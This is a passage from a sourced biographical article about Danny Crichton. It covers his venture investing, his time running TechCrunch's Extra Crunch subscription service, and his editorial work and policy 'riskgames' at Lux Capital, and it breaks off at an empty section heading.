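# Danny Crichton: career from venture investing and TechCrunch to Lux Capital

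## Education, research in South Korea and early venture investing

Danny Crichton is an American writer and editor who works for Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that backs science and technology companies. His staff page, Lux Capital's *Danny Crichton*, lists him as Partner, Research, and as editor-in-chief of all the media the firm owns. In his research role, he writes, edits and designs role-playing games about policy, while colleagues with investing posts pick the companies. He came to Lux from TechCrunch, a news site about startups, where he was managing editor. Earlier, he had been an investor at the venture firms General Catalyst and CRV.

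A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, called limited partners, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It makes money when one of those companies goes public or another company buys it. Many startups never get that far, so a fund depends on a few very large successes, and its managers choose investments with that in mind. In a 2024 interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy for OSV, Crichton said that venture investors want a company worth $100 billion rather than a sustainable business worth $300 million.

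Crichton's posts are better documented than their dates. Lux names the universities and firms but doesn't say when he was at any of them. Manhattan Institute's *Danny Crichton*, a biography from the New York think tank where he is also a fellow, dates only his Fulbright scholarship. Most of the years below therefore come from Crichton's own listing, which survives in NFX's *Danny Crichton*, an entry in a directory of investors, and in *Danny Crichton*, a profile page that reproduces his CV. The two agree on most of the years they share, but this is weak confirmation because he is presumably the source of both. The earliest and latest dates are better supported. Stanford University's *Chronological List of STS Honors Theses* dates his thesis to 2011. In *Danny Crichton Joins Lux Capital as Head of Editorial*, Crichton said he spent four years at TechCrunch, and he told O'Shaughnessy that he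 joined Lux in November 2021.

| Years | Post | Where the dates come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Honours thesis, Stanford | Stanford University |
| 2011–12 | Fulbright researcher, KAIST, South Korea | Manhattan Institute for the award; own listing for the years |
| 2012–14 | Associate, General Catalyst, Palo Alto | Own listing (CV only) |
| 2014 | TechCrunch correspondent, Seoul | Own listing |
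| 2014–15 | Doctoral student, Harvard | Own listing (CV only) |
| 2015–17 | Associate, CRV, Boston and New York | Own listing |
| 2017 | Consultant to ConsenSys; startup projects | Own listing |
| 2017–21 | TechCrunch, latterly as managing editor | Own listing; Crichton's announcement |
| November 2021 | Head of editorial at Lux Capital, now Partner, Research | Interview for OSV |
| 2024 | Fellow, Manhattan Institute | Own listing (CV only) |

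### Stanford

Crichton grew up in Minnesota and studied mathematical and computational sciences at Stanford, a degree that includes statistics. In the O'Shaughnessy interview, he traced his habit of thinking in probabilities to the degree. He said most patients want a doctor who confidently names one disease, but he prefers one who puts 30 percent on one diagnosis and 40 percent on another, and can explain what would change the odds.

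He wrote his honours thesis, *Academic Revolution and Regional Innovation: Computer Science at Stanford 1957-1970*, in a different programme, Science, Technology and Society, whose students examine how technical work and social institutions shape each other. At the start of that period computer science had no settled place in universities, and most people who worked on computers were in mathematics or engineering departments. Stanford gave the subject its own department in 1965, which brought professors, degrees and a claim on the budget. The phrase "regional innovation" points to the companies that were growing up around the campus. Other students had similar interests. Of the ten theses on Stanford's list for 2011, one dealt with venture capital and the politics of stem cell research, and another with entrepreneurial work culture in Singapore.

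The thesis won a Firestone Medal, according to the Manhattan Institute; Stanford's list of theses records no prizes. Each year Stanford recognises the top 10 percent of honours theses with either the Firestone Medal, for the social sciences, natural sciences and engineering, or the Golden Medal, for the humanities and the arts. A history can qualify as social science. Stanford University's *Senior projects recognized with university prizes* (2025) includes among the Firestone winners a thesis on technocracy in the Soviet Union from Crichton's old programme. Departments and programmes nominate the candidates, and each winner receives an engraved bronze medal and some money, according to Stanford University Libraries. In 2025, 42 students received one of the two medals. The Firestone is a real distinction among students who had already taken on a thesis, though Stanford's Kennedy Prize is more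 selective and goes to a single thesis in each of four areas.

### South Korea

Crichton lists a product management internship at Google in 2011. That year he also won a Fulbright scholarship, a US government grant for work abroad, which he used to join the graduate programme in science and technology policy at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. On his CV he describes his subject as the pipeline of Korean engineers from high school to the workforce, and government policy on education and labour. He also studied the development of an innovation ecosystem, the local supply of founders, money, universities and experienced staff that startups draw on. Lux Capital describes this work as a study of South Korea's industrial policy for startups.

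Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries, for example through subsidies, education or trade rules, and South Korea is one of its best-known cases. From the 1960s the state steered cheap credit to favoured firms and pressed them to export, and the country ended up with steelworks, shipyards and chip plants. Startups are harder to promote, because a ministry can't decide which two-person software company deserves money as easily as it can decide that the country needs steel, and a good engineer has to want to leave a safe job at a large company. A study of startup policy can therefore sensibly begin in a high school. The government still planned to put $181 million into angel investments, which are small stakes in brand-new companies, for 2015.

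In an interview in Seoul for the podcast *Notebook on Cities and Culture*, released in December 2014, Colin Marshall asked Crichton how he had come to Korea. The episode notes, in Metacast's *Korea Tour* (2014), describe his move from an interest in China "because it's China" to a more developed interest in Korea. Early exposure to Silicon Valley had left him curious about the connections between universities, industries and government, and in Korea the government did far more to create those connections.

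Much of the conversation was about whether a state can pick winners. Korea could move fast, and Crichton thought that bad strategic choices didn't last as long there as in the United States. The two men discussed a highway that came down in eight weeks, and also Ha-Joon Chang, an economist who defends industrial policy against free-market orthodoxy. The counterexample was Songdo, a new city 43 train stops outside Seoul. Seoul had grown dense because people moved there for their own reasons, whereas Songdo was a deliberate attempt to create agglomeration, the economists' term for the gains that firms and workers get from being close together. Crichton took Songdo as negative proof that people want to live near other people and that nobody can simply build innovation.

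He also thought that Korea's laws affected its entrepreneurs more than its culture did. If so, the government could help by changing those laws. He gave these opinions in a conversation two years after the Fulbright ended, and they should not be treated as findings of the KAIST research.

### General Catalyst

Crichton went from KAIST to General Catalyst in 2012, according to his CV. He almost certainly worked there, although NFX does not mention the firm. Both Lux and the Manhattan Institute name it, and the host of a City Journal podcast introduced him as a venture capitalist in Boston and Palo Alto.

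Crichton was an associate, a junior investor who works for the partners and doesn't decide what the fund buys. Associates spend much of their time sourcing, or finding companies, preferably before other firms do. Good founders can choose their investors, so sourcing is partly competing for their attention. On a podcast from Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a Stanford scholarship programme, Rex Woodbury said the task is to "find and stay top of mind for really great entrepreneurs". Woodbury said publishing helps because somebody tells a founder that an investor has just written about the subject and is worth meeting.

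At General Catalyst, Crichton used software to address the problem. He calls himself one of the founding engineers of what became SignalFire, a venture firm built around data that later spun out of General Catalyst. His tools collected data on talent, standardized the records and displayed them. People often change jobs before their new employer has announced anything, so if several strong engineers leave for the same unknown startup, an investor should probably contact the founder. Such software can widen the search beyond people the partners already know, but it can't determine whether a company is any good.

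He also did conventional scouting in labour marketplaces, computer vision, health care, hardware and manufacturing, and worked on product strategy for a mobile communications startup that the firm was incubating. The CV is the only source for these details, including the SignalFire role.

### Seoul again, and Harvard

In 2014 Crichton left investing and returned to Seoul as a correspondent for TechCrunch. He wrote a column twice a week, on subjects that included the growing split between the American and Chinese internets. He also built partnerships for TechCrunch with venture firms, government startup programmes and accelerators, and hosted a conference in the city. Lux Capital seems to credit him with more than 1,000 articles from Seoul alone. Two columns a week for a year comes to about a hundred, so the figure must cover his whole time at TechCrunch.

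The same year, he began a doctorate in public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School. His research there covered the history of public policy and data science, online labour markets and the sociology of quantification, which is the study of how institutions come to rely on numbers. He also studied funding by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a subject close to his thesis because the agency paid for a good deal of early academic computing, including at Stanford. He writes on his CV that he dropped out after discovering that Cambridge was cold in the winter. NFX lists the doctorate beside his Stanford degree without noting that he left, so anyone who read only that entry would think he had a PhD.

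### CRV

Crichton returned to venture capital in 2015, at CRV. The firm began in Boston in 1970 as Charles River Ventures, to turn MIT research into companies. It had shortened its name the year before he arrived, though his biographies use the old one.

CRV specialises in very young companies. Five years after Crichton left, it raised $1.5 billion from limited partners (Fortune, 2022). Some had been with the firm since shortly after 1970, and a new one, the state of New Mexico, contributed part of its sovereign wealth fund. Fortune also raised the concern that a bigger fund needs bigger sales to repay it, and that the pressure to reach them may not suit founders or employees. Crichton has made a related point about single companies, which can't hire the right people if they have too little money but can rarely earn their investors the return they need if they have too much.

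As an associate, Crichton covered fields that included business software sold by subscription, data infrastructure, machine learning and consumer subscriptions. The business software companies were relatively easy to judge. He told O'Shaughnessy that an investor can load the figures for 50 of them into a spreadsheet and see which is growing fastest. He contrasted this with Lux, where an investor may have to judge whether a technology is two years or a hundred years from the market.

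He lists three investments that he sourced for CRV. Slab, in San Francisco, made a system for storing a company's internal knowledge. Roam, also in San Francisco, sold subscriptions to shared housing for remote workers. Agora, in Boston, sold employee engagement software. He also helped to manage two other investments: Agolo, a New York company whose software summarised text for media and government clients, and Stella, a network through which employers shared job candidates. Other accounts of CRV's investments also include Stella. The claim that he sourced the first three rests on his own account and would be hard to check, because venture firms rarely publish who sourced an investment.

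An investor who finds a company still has to persuade the partners to back it. Crichton, who has dealt with three partnerships in his career, says an investor who doesn't come in "pounding the table" for a founder, against opposition, will never make an investment. Telling the partners that the founder seems good but that their objections may be right is a way to lose the argument. Even when unsure, venture capitalists also have to sound certain to limited partners, other firms and founders.

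This work is awkward for someone who, like Crichton, prefers to give his diagnoses as percentages. He told O'Shaughnessy about a job interview at the consulting firm Bain, where he proposed a couple of dozen ways to rescue the failing company in a case study. The right answer was to let it go bankrupt, and Bain turned him down for lacking a "client facing personality". He said writing suits him better because a writer has to convince only an editor and a publisher. Readers can walk away, and many of them like an author who admits doubt. He gave that explanation in 2024, after years as a full-time editor, and it makes the choice sound simpler than it was, since he went from investing to writing and back again between 2012 and 2017.

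### 2017

Crichton left CRV in 2017 and spent part of the year on shorter projects. He advised ConsenSys, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, as it launched an investment arm, ConsenSys Ventures. His advice covered finding companies to invest in, hiring, partnerships and press relations.

He also tried out his own startup ideas in media subscriptions, event management, tools for programmers, business software and, according to his CV, "way more verticals than I should have". NFX names a company, Ex Cathedra Labs, and lists him as an angel investor who puts in between $10,000 and $50,000 at a time. Neither Lux nor the Manhattan Institute mentions the company. By the end of the year he was back at TechCrunch. His CV lists him as executive editor, while NFX lists him as a contributing writer who became an editor in 2018. Media subscriptions was the only one of his startup ideas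 that he went on to try there.

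## TechCrunch and the attempt to sell subscriptions

Crichton told OSV that he stuck to writing later in his career because a writer has fewer people to convince than an investor and can admit doubt in print. He contrasted this with a consulting firm that takes $5 million from a client, studies a problem for six months and finds that the honest answer is "we don't know". He said no partner could report that to the client.

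Crichton joined TechCrunch in 2017 in a job that was only partly writing. He also helped launch a subscription service for the site, which the American telephone company Verizon owned. The service needed funding from Verizon and readers willing to pay every month, so he again needed other people's approval.

### His duties, and the record of them

When he joined Lux in 2021, Crichton wrote that he had spent the previous four years as managing editor at TechCrunch. His CV lists him as executive editor until 2019 and managing editor after that, so the announcement probably applies his later title to all four years. He had that title by June 2020, when TechCrunch's newsletter *Extra Crunch Friday* (2020) called him managing editor.

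As executive editor, he worked mainly on the subscription service. He wrote its members' newsletter twice a week and programmed the software that tracked the service's growth. As managing editor, he edited about a dozen staff writers, from choosing stories to copyediting, and co-hosted 150 episodes of *Equity*, TechCrunch's podcast about venture capital. According to Lux Capital, he also co-managed a freelance budget of several million dollars and helped to programme stages at Disrupt, TechCrunch's main conference, in San Francisco and Berlin.

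He also kept writing, and counts more than 800 articles on his CV. The most-read was an interview with an author about the history of air conditioning. Much of his reporting on semiconductors, data infrastructure, financial technology and disaster technology must date from 2017–2021, although the Manhattan Institute lists it as work he did "while abroad", which would put it in Seoul in 2014. Crichton himself named semiconductors and disaster technology among the subjects of his four years as an editor, and the CV gives mostly different subjects for the Seoul column.

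Crichton's time as an investor led him to conceive and build the TechCrunch List, a database of investors willing to commit money first, sorted into 22 categories that ranged from consumer brands to space. He had spent years finding founders for investors, and had returned to TechCrunch frustrated that few venture capitalists would back a founder until another firm had committed money. More than 1,200 founders sent in recommendations, and the List opened in July 2020 with nearly 400 names, according to Silicon Florist's *Searching for a VC that’s likely to be the first money in?* (2020). The method was limited because TechCrunch asked founders which investors had been instrumental in their own fundraising, so the recommendations came from people who had already raised money.

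### How TechCrunch made money

Crichton gives his fullest account of the business in *TechCrunch+ Termination*, a Lux Capital essay he wrote in February 2024, days after TechCrunch announced that it would close the subscription service. He had left TechCrunch more than two years earlier. He writes that the site had two good sources of income, neither of which could grow much.

The first was advertising. Crichton estimates that TechCrunch's ad space was worth five to ten times as much per thousand page views as that of HuffPost, a general news site under the same owner. It was worth more because startup founders might be reading. A founder who picks a cloud provider or a payments company in the first months of a startup may stay with it for years, and the bill grows with the startup. Large technology companies therefore bought space partly to keep their rivals out of it.

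TechCrunch filled much of that space with very little work. An article on Elon Musk's latest statement took about 15 minutes to write and could bring in 100,000 page views or more, most of them through Google. At times, Google Search and Google News supplied over 90 percent of the site's traffic. Articles about startups got a fraction of the readers that articles about Musk or Apple did, since people don't search for companies they have never heard of. TechCrunch published them anyway because founders read them, and advertisers paid high prices to reach founders.

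The second source of revenue was events, above all Disrupt, which drew around 10,000 people a year. TechCrunch sold founders cheap passes and charged executives from older companies a great deal to attend alongside them. Costs were low because most events were in San Francisco, speakers appeared for free, reporters already knew whom to invite, and the site advertised the tickets.

Crichton thought that neither advertising nor conferences scaled. Only so many companies will pay extravagant prices for advertising, and a flagship conference loses its appeal if it happens every other month. Revenue from both also falls when the economy shrinks. Subscriptions were meant to be the "third leg" of the business, bringing in more predictable revenue.

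Travis Bernard, who ran audience development, had given similar reasons at the time in *The Launch*, an interview published by Piano, which supplied the subscription software. Google and Facebook were taking most digital advertising revenue, and to keep its own advertising income rising, TechCrunch would have had to chase ever larger audiences with more general coverage. Bernard said it didn't want to water itself down like that. By Crichton's account, though, the site already depended on its general coverage.

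### Extra Crunch and the EC-1

TechCrunch launched Extra Crunch on February 12, 2019, at $15 a month. Everything that had been free stayed free. Subscribers got additional articles, a faster reading mode, event benefits, and conference calls on which the staff discussed company earnings and stock market listings. TechCrunch later added offers from other companies. The offers listed by Talking Biz News included $1,000 in Amazon Web Services credit for members who paid $150 a year. A founder could get back more than the annual fee in the first month, and the perk would then give them little reason to renew.

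Crichton was not the only person behind the idea, though his CV says he "conceived, developed, launched, and managed" the service. Bernard told Piano that the project took two years, the first spent on research, so work would have begun around early 2017, before Crichton came back. Digiday's launch report, *TechCrunch unveils a subscription product, Extra Crunch*, names Bernard as the product lead. Crichton dates the planning he took part in to late 2017 and early 2018 and calls himself the founding editor, which fits this evidence better. Talking Biz News' *Tech Crunch is starting a subscription product called Extra Crunch* shows that he wrote the launch announcement with Matthew Panzarino, the editor in chief, and Eric Eldon, a colleague.

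Some of the articles gave founders practical advice, such as when to hire a full-time lawyer. The others were long profiles of single startups, which TechCrunch called EC-1s after the S-1, the form a US company files before it sells shares to the public. In an S-1, the company has to explain where its money comes from and what could go wrong. Private companies publish nothing similar, however large they are, and by the late 2010s there were hundreds of "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. Crichton's example was Flexport, a logistics company whose value few people in technology could have explained.

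An EC-1 was supposed to supply that explanation. Each one told the story of a company's founding, then analysed its revenue model and the peculiarities of its product. The one on StockX, a resale market for trainers and other goods, described how the company built its fake-detection team by hiring obsessive collectors. The first, published at the launch, was about Patreon, which helps artists and writers sell subscriptions, an irony Crichton says he intended.

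TechCrunch paid a freelance writer about $10,000 for an EC-1, a company profile of roughly 10,000 words, which also required travel expenses, time and several editors. If advertisers paid $20 per thousand page views, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic, an article about Musk written in 15 minutes would earn $2,000 from 100,000 views, and five such articles would cover the writer's fee. Crichton had hundreds of companies on his target list. TechCrunch published five profiles in 2019, stopped during the pandemic and revived the series in 2021, according to Media Survey's *TechCrunch Extra Crunch*.

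TechCrunch never published a subscriber count for the service, so the only evidence of how it did is a few scattered claims. Crichton says it reached "tens of thousands" of subscribers, with decent growth but relatively high churn, so he had to keep replacing people who cancelled. Lux Capital credits him with building it to seven figures of revenue, presumably per year. The two claims are compatible, since 20,000 people paying $150 a year would bring in $3 million, and it would take about 67,000 to reach $10 million. The service still fell short of TechCrunch's hopes. Bernard told Digiday that he eventually wanted to convert 1 to 2 percent of readers, which would have meant 90,000 to 180,000 subscribers, based on about 9 million visitors a month.

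TechCrunch renamed the service TechCrunch+ in September 2021, shortly before Crichton left. A year later the company reported growth of 142 percent and an 82 percent increase in revenue (TheWrap, 2024). If the first number counts subscribers, the average subscriber was paying about a quarter less than the year before. A price cut may be the reason, since an annual subscription cost $89 by the end. In January 2024 TechCrunch laid off eight people and announced that it would shut TechCrunch+ down. A spokesperson said the changes were not about cutting costs.

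### Two explanations of the failure

Crichton has explained what went wrong twice, eight months apart, and the two explanations differ on an important point. In the February 2024 essay, he wrote that TechCrunch had the money, audience and editors but lacked writers. Two decades of layoffs had driven thousands of business reporters out of journalism, and the good ones who remained had jobs at Bloomberg or *The Wall Street Journal*. One freelancer, who used to write magazine cover stories, asked for $100,000. Others had spent so long producing short articles for clicks that they couldn't write a coherent story longer than 500 words. Staff reporters could do the work, but spending weeks on a vertical farming company kept them from writing the Apple stories that funded such work.

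By October 2024, when he spoke to OSV, Crichton was also citing a lack of money. "We never had the resources," he said. The service needed five to ten writers, by his account, and had two. Verizon would approve a budget, he would hire people, and halfway through the year he would learn that the budget had been halved. He had already spent that half, as planned, so nothing was left for the remaining six months, and one year TechCrunch let people go at the end of July. Almost everyone he hired there was eventually fired or laid off, or left because they saw it coming. Meanwhile, outsiders were publishing similar work for free. He named the podcast *Acquired* and the newsletters *The Generalist* and *Not Boring*, which analyzed technology companies at length, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which published advice for founders.

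Both versions can be partly right if one applies to freelance work and the other to permanent jobs. A freelance budget of several million dollars can pay for many $10,000 features, so fees were probably not what held the EC-1 back. But a good reporter at Bloomberg has little reason to move to a company that may abolish the job in July, so some of the shortage Crichton found must have come from what he could offer. The newsletters also weaken the February version, because people who could write long, well-informed profiles of startups existed, and several of them preferred to own the publication.

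The launch plan also makes it hard to see who was going to write a steady supply of 10,000-word profiles. Panzarino and Bernard told Digiday in 2019 that Extra Crunch wouldn't take reporters away from their normal work, and that TechCrunch had hired two editors and a marketing lead for it. Other evidence supports Crichton's memory of instability at Verizon. A few months before the launch, the company wrote down the value of its media group by $4.6 billion, and in January 2019 it laid off 7 percent of the group's staff. Panzarino did say, though, that the push for subscriptions had come from TechCrunch and not from Verizon.

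M.G. Siegler, an early TechCrunch writer who later became a venture capitalist, largely agreed with the February essay. In *The Crunch*, he put more weight on the succession of owners, from AOL to Verizon to private equity, whose incentives were never going to match the site's. He also thought TechCrunch was doing too much at once, with events, newsletters, video and a paid tier all competing for the same resources. He left long before Extra Crunch existed, so his view is informed opinion about the company rather than direct evidence about the service.

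Other publishers were also retreating from subscriptions. Axios' *News companies reverse course on hard subscriptions* (2024) used TechCrunch+ as one of its examples. It said that publishers generally had to spend on premium work long before subscription income arrived, and few had the reserves to wait. This favours the October explanation.

Crichton told OSV that the readers "were already here" and that TechCrunch had failed to give them the product they deserved. Jacob Cohen Donnelly, who writes the trade newsletter *A Media Operator*, concluded from the figures in the February essay that TechCrunch had traffic but no real audience. Someone who arrives from Google to read about Musk is not a founder looking for advice, he argued in *TechCrunch’s Problems Are More Existential*, and probably won't come back, let alone pay. Actual founders could go to a publication about their own industry,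 such as Skift for travel or FreightWaves for trucking. Donnelly had thought in 2019 that the subscription made sense, but by 2024 he took its closure as proof that it hadn't worked, because companies seldom shut a profitable product.

"No audience" is too strong, since more than 15,000 people a year went to TechCrunch's events. But the objection does weaken the case for the original target. If nine in ten of those 9 million monthly visitors came from Google and none of them subscribed, Bernard's 1 to 2 percent of all readers would be 10 to 20 percent of the remaining 900,000. This estimate is rough because Google's share was sometimes lower and some searchers were surely founders. Still, it suggests that eight more writers and a steady budget would have improved the service without making it very large, and neither of Crichton's explanations addresses this limit.

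*TechCrunch layoffs in Europe total 10* (Roush, 2025) cites estimates from the trade paper *Press Gazette* that TechCrunch's traffic fell from 12.12 million visitors in September 2024 to 9.4 million in April 2025. Yahoo, which had succeeded Verizon as owner, sold TechCrunch to the investment firm Regent in March 2025.

In the February essay, Crichton had also pointed out that anyone who understands venture capital well enough to report on it can earn several times as much at a venture firm. Siegler, who had himself moved from TechCrunch to venture capital, wrote that the move had become common enough to have a name, "TC-to-VC". Venture firms had been asking Crichton to join them for years, but he found most of them boring. Lux contacted him in late summer 2021.

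## Lux Capital: the newsletter, the podcast and riskgaming

Crichton started at Lux in November 2021 as head of editorial, working from New York. In the announcement, he complained that venture capital avoids hard problems. He said investors were bidding up "the most mundane software imaginable", while few would fund difficult science or defence. He blamed fear of the unknown, of failure, of being the only firm to back something, and of giving up a business model that already worked. He also thought these investors were acting against their own financial interests.

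That last claim is doubtful. A typical venture fund has about ten years to return its investors' money, and difficult science can take much longer to reach the market. A firm may prefer business software simply for that reason. His complaint was also becoming outdated on defence. In January 2023, Lux Capital's *“Securities” is back* quoted a profile of Josh Wolfe, one of the firm's founders, that described a new groundswell of support for defence startups in Silicon Valley.

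Lux does take the kind of risk Crichton had in mind. Lux Capital's *Forecasting Futureforming* announced the firm's eighth fund, its largest to date, which raised $1.15 billion for young companies in "hard science and deep technology". The firm has backed eGenesis, which engineers pigs to grow organs for human patients, and Anduril, which makes weapons and surveillance systems. Crichton said his own goal was to persuade scientists, engineers and founders, the people Lux wants to invest in, to look beyond Silicon Valley's usual concerns.

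### Writing for an investor

Lux's newsletter, podcast and game materials are investor-owned media, meaning that an investment firm pays for and controls them. Lux gives them away, so they must benefit the firm indirectly, for example when a founder who has read an essay brings it a startup. Crichton had spent his years at General Catalyst and CRV trying to find such founders before other investors did.

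The arrangement also spared him budget cuts like those Verizon had imposed at TechCrunch. He told OSV that his games have no fixed budget at Lux and that he can ask for money when an opportunity comes up. One event, held with Mike Bloomberg, grew out of "an introduction of an introduction" and drew five major generals and two congressmen. He doubted he could have done it under an annual plan. The funding is not guaranteed, however, because a small partnership can change its mind as quickly as a company like Verizon.

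Working for Lux also gives Crichton access to people a freelance writer would have found harder to reach. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came on the podcast, and the Navy's head of procurement gave an interview for the first game.

The conflict of interest is that Lux owns shares in companies whose fields Crichton writes about. In artificial intelligence, the companies that Lux Capital has backed include:

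- Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots
- Sakana AI, a model developer in Tokyo
- EvolutionaryScale, which builds models for the life sciences
- Maven AGI, which sells customer support agents

Even if Crichton believes everything he writes, an essay in which he raises expectations of AI or urges the Pentagon to buy from startups could make Lux's holdings more valuable.

Lux does some of this promotion openly. The January 2023 issue that introduced his games also presented two new Lux investments, including Osmo, which uses AI to predict how a molecule will smell. Wolfe co-founded Osmo, and Lux co-led its $60 million first round. When a co-founder of the video company Runway appeared on the podcast in November 2025, the episode notes identified Runway as a Lux investment. Readers can discount promotion that Lux labels, but they can't easily tell which subjects an editor has avoided.

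Crichton sometimes disagrees with the people his employer wants to court. In April 2025 he and his colleague Laurence Pevsner ran games at a conference in Austin for founders, investors and defence officials who hoped to rebuild American manufacturing. He wrote afterwards, in Lux Capital's *The Pessimistic Turn in Reindustrialization*, that President Trump's unpredictable trade policy had killed the revival before it began. This is fair evidence that he is independent of the industry's mood, although criticism of a company in Lux's own portfolio would be much stronger.

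### The partner title

Crichton's present title, Partner, Research, probably doesn't mean that he decides what the fund buys, although "partner" usually means that in venture capital. Lux Capital also gives the title to staff in law, accounting, finance and communications, and it lists Pevsner, who is also Partner, Research, under "Development and Operations" rather than "Investing". The investments section of Crichton's staff page is empty, which is consistent with a non-investing role but is weak evidence, since the page also has dummy Latin text in place of a paragraph about his life outside work.

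Lux changed Crichton's title sometime after October 2024, when OSV still introduced him as head of editorial. An undated episode of the podcast Austin Next calls him Head of Editorial and Risk Gaming, which may have been an intermediate title. Pevsner was director of programming for the games around the end of 2024, according to Lux Capital's *Introducing our new scenario Powering Up*, and Partner, Research by about January 2026. If Lux promoted the two men together, it did so in 2025, but that is a guess.

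### From "Securities" to Riskgaming

Crichton's newsletter and podcast at Lux were originally called "Securities", with the quotation marks. The newsletter came out weekly, except when its software failed. It began on TinyLetter and moved to Revue, a Twitter-owned service that Elon Musk shut down after buying Twitter. Crichton spent the two-month break that followed designing his first game. The newsletter returned on Lux's own website in January 2023 and at some stage used MailChimp to send its emails. Crichton moved it to Substack in April 2025 because he was tired of maintaining the code.

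In April 2024 Lux released that first game to the public and renamed both publications Riskgaming. In the launch essay, Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*, Crichton wrote that the newsletter and podcast would concentrate on risk and decision-making, already their most popular subjects. The top podcast episode was a discussion of bias with Kahneman, the former poker player Annie Duke and others. With the move to Substack, Lux then split the newsletter into separate editions for Crichton's essays, edited interviews, event announcements and a weekly list of recommended reading, a list Lux had started years before Crichton arrived.

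As editor-in-chief, Crichton is in charge of both publications, but it is less clear how much he now publishes. The podcast released about 45 episodes in 2025 and stayed weekly through January 2026, according to the feed that carries Lux Capital's *How America holds it all together* (2025). The next episode came out on February 25 and was still the newest in September. Reletter's directory entry, *Riskgaming by Lux Capital*, listed 257 issues of the newsletter by about January 2026 and classified it as daily. Daily seems too frequent for a publication built around a weekly roundup, even with the extra editions.

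Pevsner hosts games with Crichton, joins him for some podcast interviews and is one of the newsletter's listed authors. Chris Gates produces the podcast and produced the first game, and Ian Curtiss, an independent designer, created two of the later ones.

### How a riskgame works

Crichton told OSV that he started the games to bring together people from technology, business, science and government. When events resumed after the pandemic, people were glad to be back but found them much like the old ones. He knew from foreign policy that wargames could bring these groups together. Prussian officers trained with a wargame called Kriegsspiel in the nineteenth century, and the Pentagon still uses such games.

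The Hoover Institution's *Game Concept and Introduction* (2023) describes a conventional crisis simulation, the kind he departed from. Players form teams of five or more, with roles such as defence minister, economic adviser and military commander, and each team draws up a strategic plan for an imaginary country. The game has two moves. The organisers play the adversary and decide how it responds. The players on a team may argue, but they are all trying to help the same country.

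In a riskgame, each player has their own character with private goals and acts independently. No judge rules on whether a move is plausible, and nobody tells the players what they ought to do. Crichton supplies only incentives, such as a share price, a poll rating or a number of subscribers. A player may choose what is best for society, but usually ends up worse off as a result.

Instead of judges, a spreadsheet scores the players' decisions. The scores still depend on Crichton's opinions, because he has to decide beforehand how much a given choice should hurt a share price. Lux publishes the spreadsheet with the rest of the materials, so players can inspect the formulas.

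The full version lasts three to four hours and has six to ten players, according to Lux Capital's current *Riskgaming* page. A shorter version for conferences lasts about an hour and can involve 50 people. Crichton ran the early games entirely on paper and banned phones. He says he has never seen anyone reach for one.

### Hampton at the Cross-Roads

Crichton starts each scenario with a question and reports on it, much as he would for an article. For the first one, he asked why the United States keeps such important naval facilities around Norfolk, Virginia, which he calls the country's fastest-sinking city. About half of the country's aircraft carriers are based there. His early description of the game named the Norfolk Naval Shipyard, a government repair yard, but the finished game is about a privately owned yard that builds carriers. Its real counterpart is across the water in Newport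 News.

Lux Capital's *Hampton at the Cross-Roads* begins in 2024, after a hurricane has wrecked the area and badly damaged a carrier. Six characters have to decide what happens next. All want the shipyard to survive in some form, but each has a good reason to let someone else pay to protect it.

The mayor of Newport News, a trained engineer, campaigned on preparing the city for climate change. But flood protection would require higher taxes now, and most voters don't work at the shipyard. They may reasonably ask why Washington shouldn't pay, since the Navy defends the whole country. The mayor is running for re-election and receives $500,000 in campaign money in each scene, or round of the game. The safer choice is to spend that money on the campaign and wait for federal help.

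The local congressman could try to get that help, but he is also up for re-election. He and the mayor belong to similar parties but are bitter enemies, because he supported the mayor's opponent last time. A joint rescue plan would give the mayor something to boast about. The congressman has $2.5 million a scene from a political fund, five times the mayor's income, and can use it to damage the mayor instead.

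The shipyard's chief executive starts with $100 million, far more than anyone else, and understands that a stronger yard could be good business. But the chief executive also has the clearest reason to postpone repairs. The money is never replenished, everyone can see the balance, and spending it pushes down the share price. If the price falls too far, the board will replace the chief executive.

The union president wants more members. Each one brings in $200 a scene, so the union's income depends on how many people the yard employs and what share of them join. A yard with 10,000 workers and 60 percent membership would bring in $1.2 million a scene, while one twice the size with 20 percent membership would bring in $800,000. The president also wants new carrier contracts, but can gain more by organising the existing workforce than by helping the company grow.

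The admiral asks Congress to pay for up to three carriers, and each additional ship makes the deal less likely to pass. He hopes to become chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, and a defeat in the Senate would hurt his chances. He would rather see a deal with no carriers pass than a deal for three fail, although a deal with none would be a disaster for the yard. The White House also wants most of the jobs to be unionized, which the chief executive and the congressman oppose.

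The sixth character is a journalist who needs subscribers for a Substack newsletter. The journalist can publish three articles in each scene, praising or attacking the other characters, and also forecasts the company's share price. When an article damages a politician's reputation, the politician has one more reason to avoid an unpopular decision.

A better outcome is possible if the company accepts lower earnings and the politicians accept lower poll numbers. Crichton told OSV about a real case of the same problem. About ten years earlier, he had taken part in a forum of some 18 chief executives of American energy companies, who knew their grids needed investment. One explained that the first company to invest would report a slightly lower return than its competitors, and analysts would blame its chief executive. So none wanted to go first, although they could all have invested at the same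 time.

Margaux MacColl, a reporter for The Information, played the union president shortly before the game's public launch. She offered the congressman $2 million, the union's opening balance, to support more union jobs. He then met privately with the chief executive and came out promising that he had defended MacColl. By then Crichton had watched about 16 teams play, and he said each had found a new strategy.

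Shortsighted play in Hampton is weak evidence about how real shipyards work, because Crichton wrote the rule that makes spending hurt the share price, and real shareholders sometimes reward investment. The game can show how the yard might stay exposed to flooding without anyone being stupid or wanting it to flood.

### Powering Up and Southwest Silicon

Curtiss designed the next two scenarios. Lux Capital's *Powering Up* is about China's electric vehicle market. Its characters include the China president of an American carmaker, and players have to cope with tariffs, supply problems and possible corruption scandals. They trade private information and "social capital", meaning useful relationships, which can be worth more than cash at the right moment.

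In Southwest Silicon, a game Lux released in September 2025, nine characters compete for water in Arizona. New semiconductor factories need it, and so do farms whose water rights go back about 150 years. The factories also bring workers who need houses, and in Phoenix a developer has to show that a new house will have water for a hundred years. While the game was in development, Crichton told OSV that reporting might show that farmers and chipmakers had less to fight about than it seemed from a distance.

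Other scenarios cover biotechnology and markets for information. Two early ones were about AI, one on national security and the other on elections.

### What the players learn

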